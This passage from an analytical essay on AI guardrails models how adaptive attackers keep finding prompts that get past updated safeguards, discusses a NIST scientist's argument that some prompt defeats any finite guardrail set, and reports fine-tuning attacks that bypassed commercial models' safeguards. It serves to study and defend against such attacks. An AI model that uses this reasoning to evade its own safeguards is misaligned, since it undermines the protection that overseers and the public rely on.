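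An 18.8 per cent failure rate would be unacceptable on a road, and nothing guarantees a similar rate outside the simulator. But the experiments could have shown that ReGuard performed badly, and readers can compare its failure rate with those of alternatives. The experiments also showed that ReGuard approved 44 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed to save the car. A convergence proof based on the learned value would not have revealed this, because it would have assumed that the value was correct.

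Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail works for only one fixed definition of safety.

### Attackers who respond to updates

People who attack language models can study a guardrail and change their attacks to defeat it, which the obstacles in the driving task did not do. The rule for how a guardrail's failures change over time therefore depends on the attackers as well as the designer.

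Suppose attackers know 100 prompts that get past a guardrail, and each update blocks half of the prompts that work. On a fixed list of test prompts, the number that succeed falls from 100 to 50 to 25, and V looks excellent. Now let attackers invent c new working prompts for every one that the update blocks. The total then follows

V(t+1) = V(t)/2 + c·V(t)/2.

With c = 0.5, the total falls to 75 and then 56, but with c = 1.2 it rises to 110 and then 121, even though the score on the fixed list is the same in both cases. c can also change when attackers get better tools or start sharing their results, and a proof based on the old value then no longer applies.

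This is another coupled system, in which each side's update is an input to the other's. Control engineers usually assume a limit on what an opponent can do, as they do for a moving target or a gust of wind. Singh and colleagues derive such a limit for disturbances to their controller's input, though their simulation doesn't confirm it. It is hard to say what the limit should be for an opponent who can write any text.

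*Calibrated Transparency* claims that its properties hold against attackers with less than a critical amount of computing power. It sets this amount by experiment, as the smallest budget with which testers cause violations at a rate of at least 10 per cent. Below that budget, violations could still occur at a rate of 9 per cent. A more skilful attacker might also need much less computing power than the testers did.

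### Vassilev's impossibility argument

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. His proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that a consistent mathematical theory with a finite set of basic rules leaves some true statements unprovable if it is rich enough to include arithmetic. Adding rules doesn't end the problem, because the larger theory has gaps of its own. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, some prompt likewise gets past any finite set of guardrails, however carefully people design it.

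The guardrails come first, and the prompt that defeats them depends on what they are. The result doesn't imply that one prompt defeats every guardrail, or that a known attack keeps working after an update. It also doesn't give attackers a method for finding the prompt.

The argument assumes that the guardrails let useful requests through, since a system that refuses everything has no harmful output to extract. It also assumes that human language is endlessly varied. Real models limit prompt length, so a finite list could in principle cover every prompt. But no one could check that list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens.

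NIST presents the result as a proof that conventional security models can never make AI completely unassailable. A Lyapunov argument therefore cannot use zero as its target when V is the number of prompts that could defeat the current guardrails, because no sequence of finite updates brings V to zero.

Average risk can still fall, because it depends on how often people find a working prompt, while the theorem is only about whether one exists. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month and one in 1,000 succeeds, for ten successes a month. If each monthly update doubles the average number of attempts needed per success, the expected successes fall to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 over the next three months. They tend to zero even though a working prompt exists every month, as the theorem requires.

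Whether updates have this effect has to be measured. Vassilev recommends constant testing by teams that search for new attacks, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He told NIST's readers that the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which Help Net Security also reports. This depends on the budgets of both sides and can stop being true if attacks become cheaper.

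Some attackers don't depend on prompts. Help Net Security cites tests by a Stanford laboratory in which fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 per cent of cases and those of GPT-4o in 57 per cent. These are older models, but the tests illustrate another way the dynamics can change, since the attacker alters the system that a proof would describe.

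The average is also the wrong measure for some harms. A shop can accept a small and falling number of fraudulent orders, but if the harmful output is a workable recipe for a biological weapon, one success could outweigh thousands of blocked attempts. The designer then needs a limit on the probability that any attempt ever succeeds. In the example with doubling costs, the expected successes over all months add up to 20, so serious damage can occur well before the monthly figure approaches zero.
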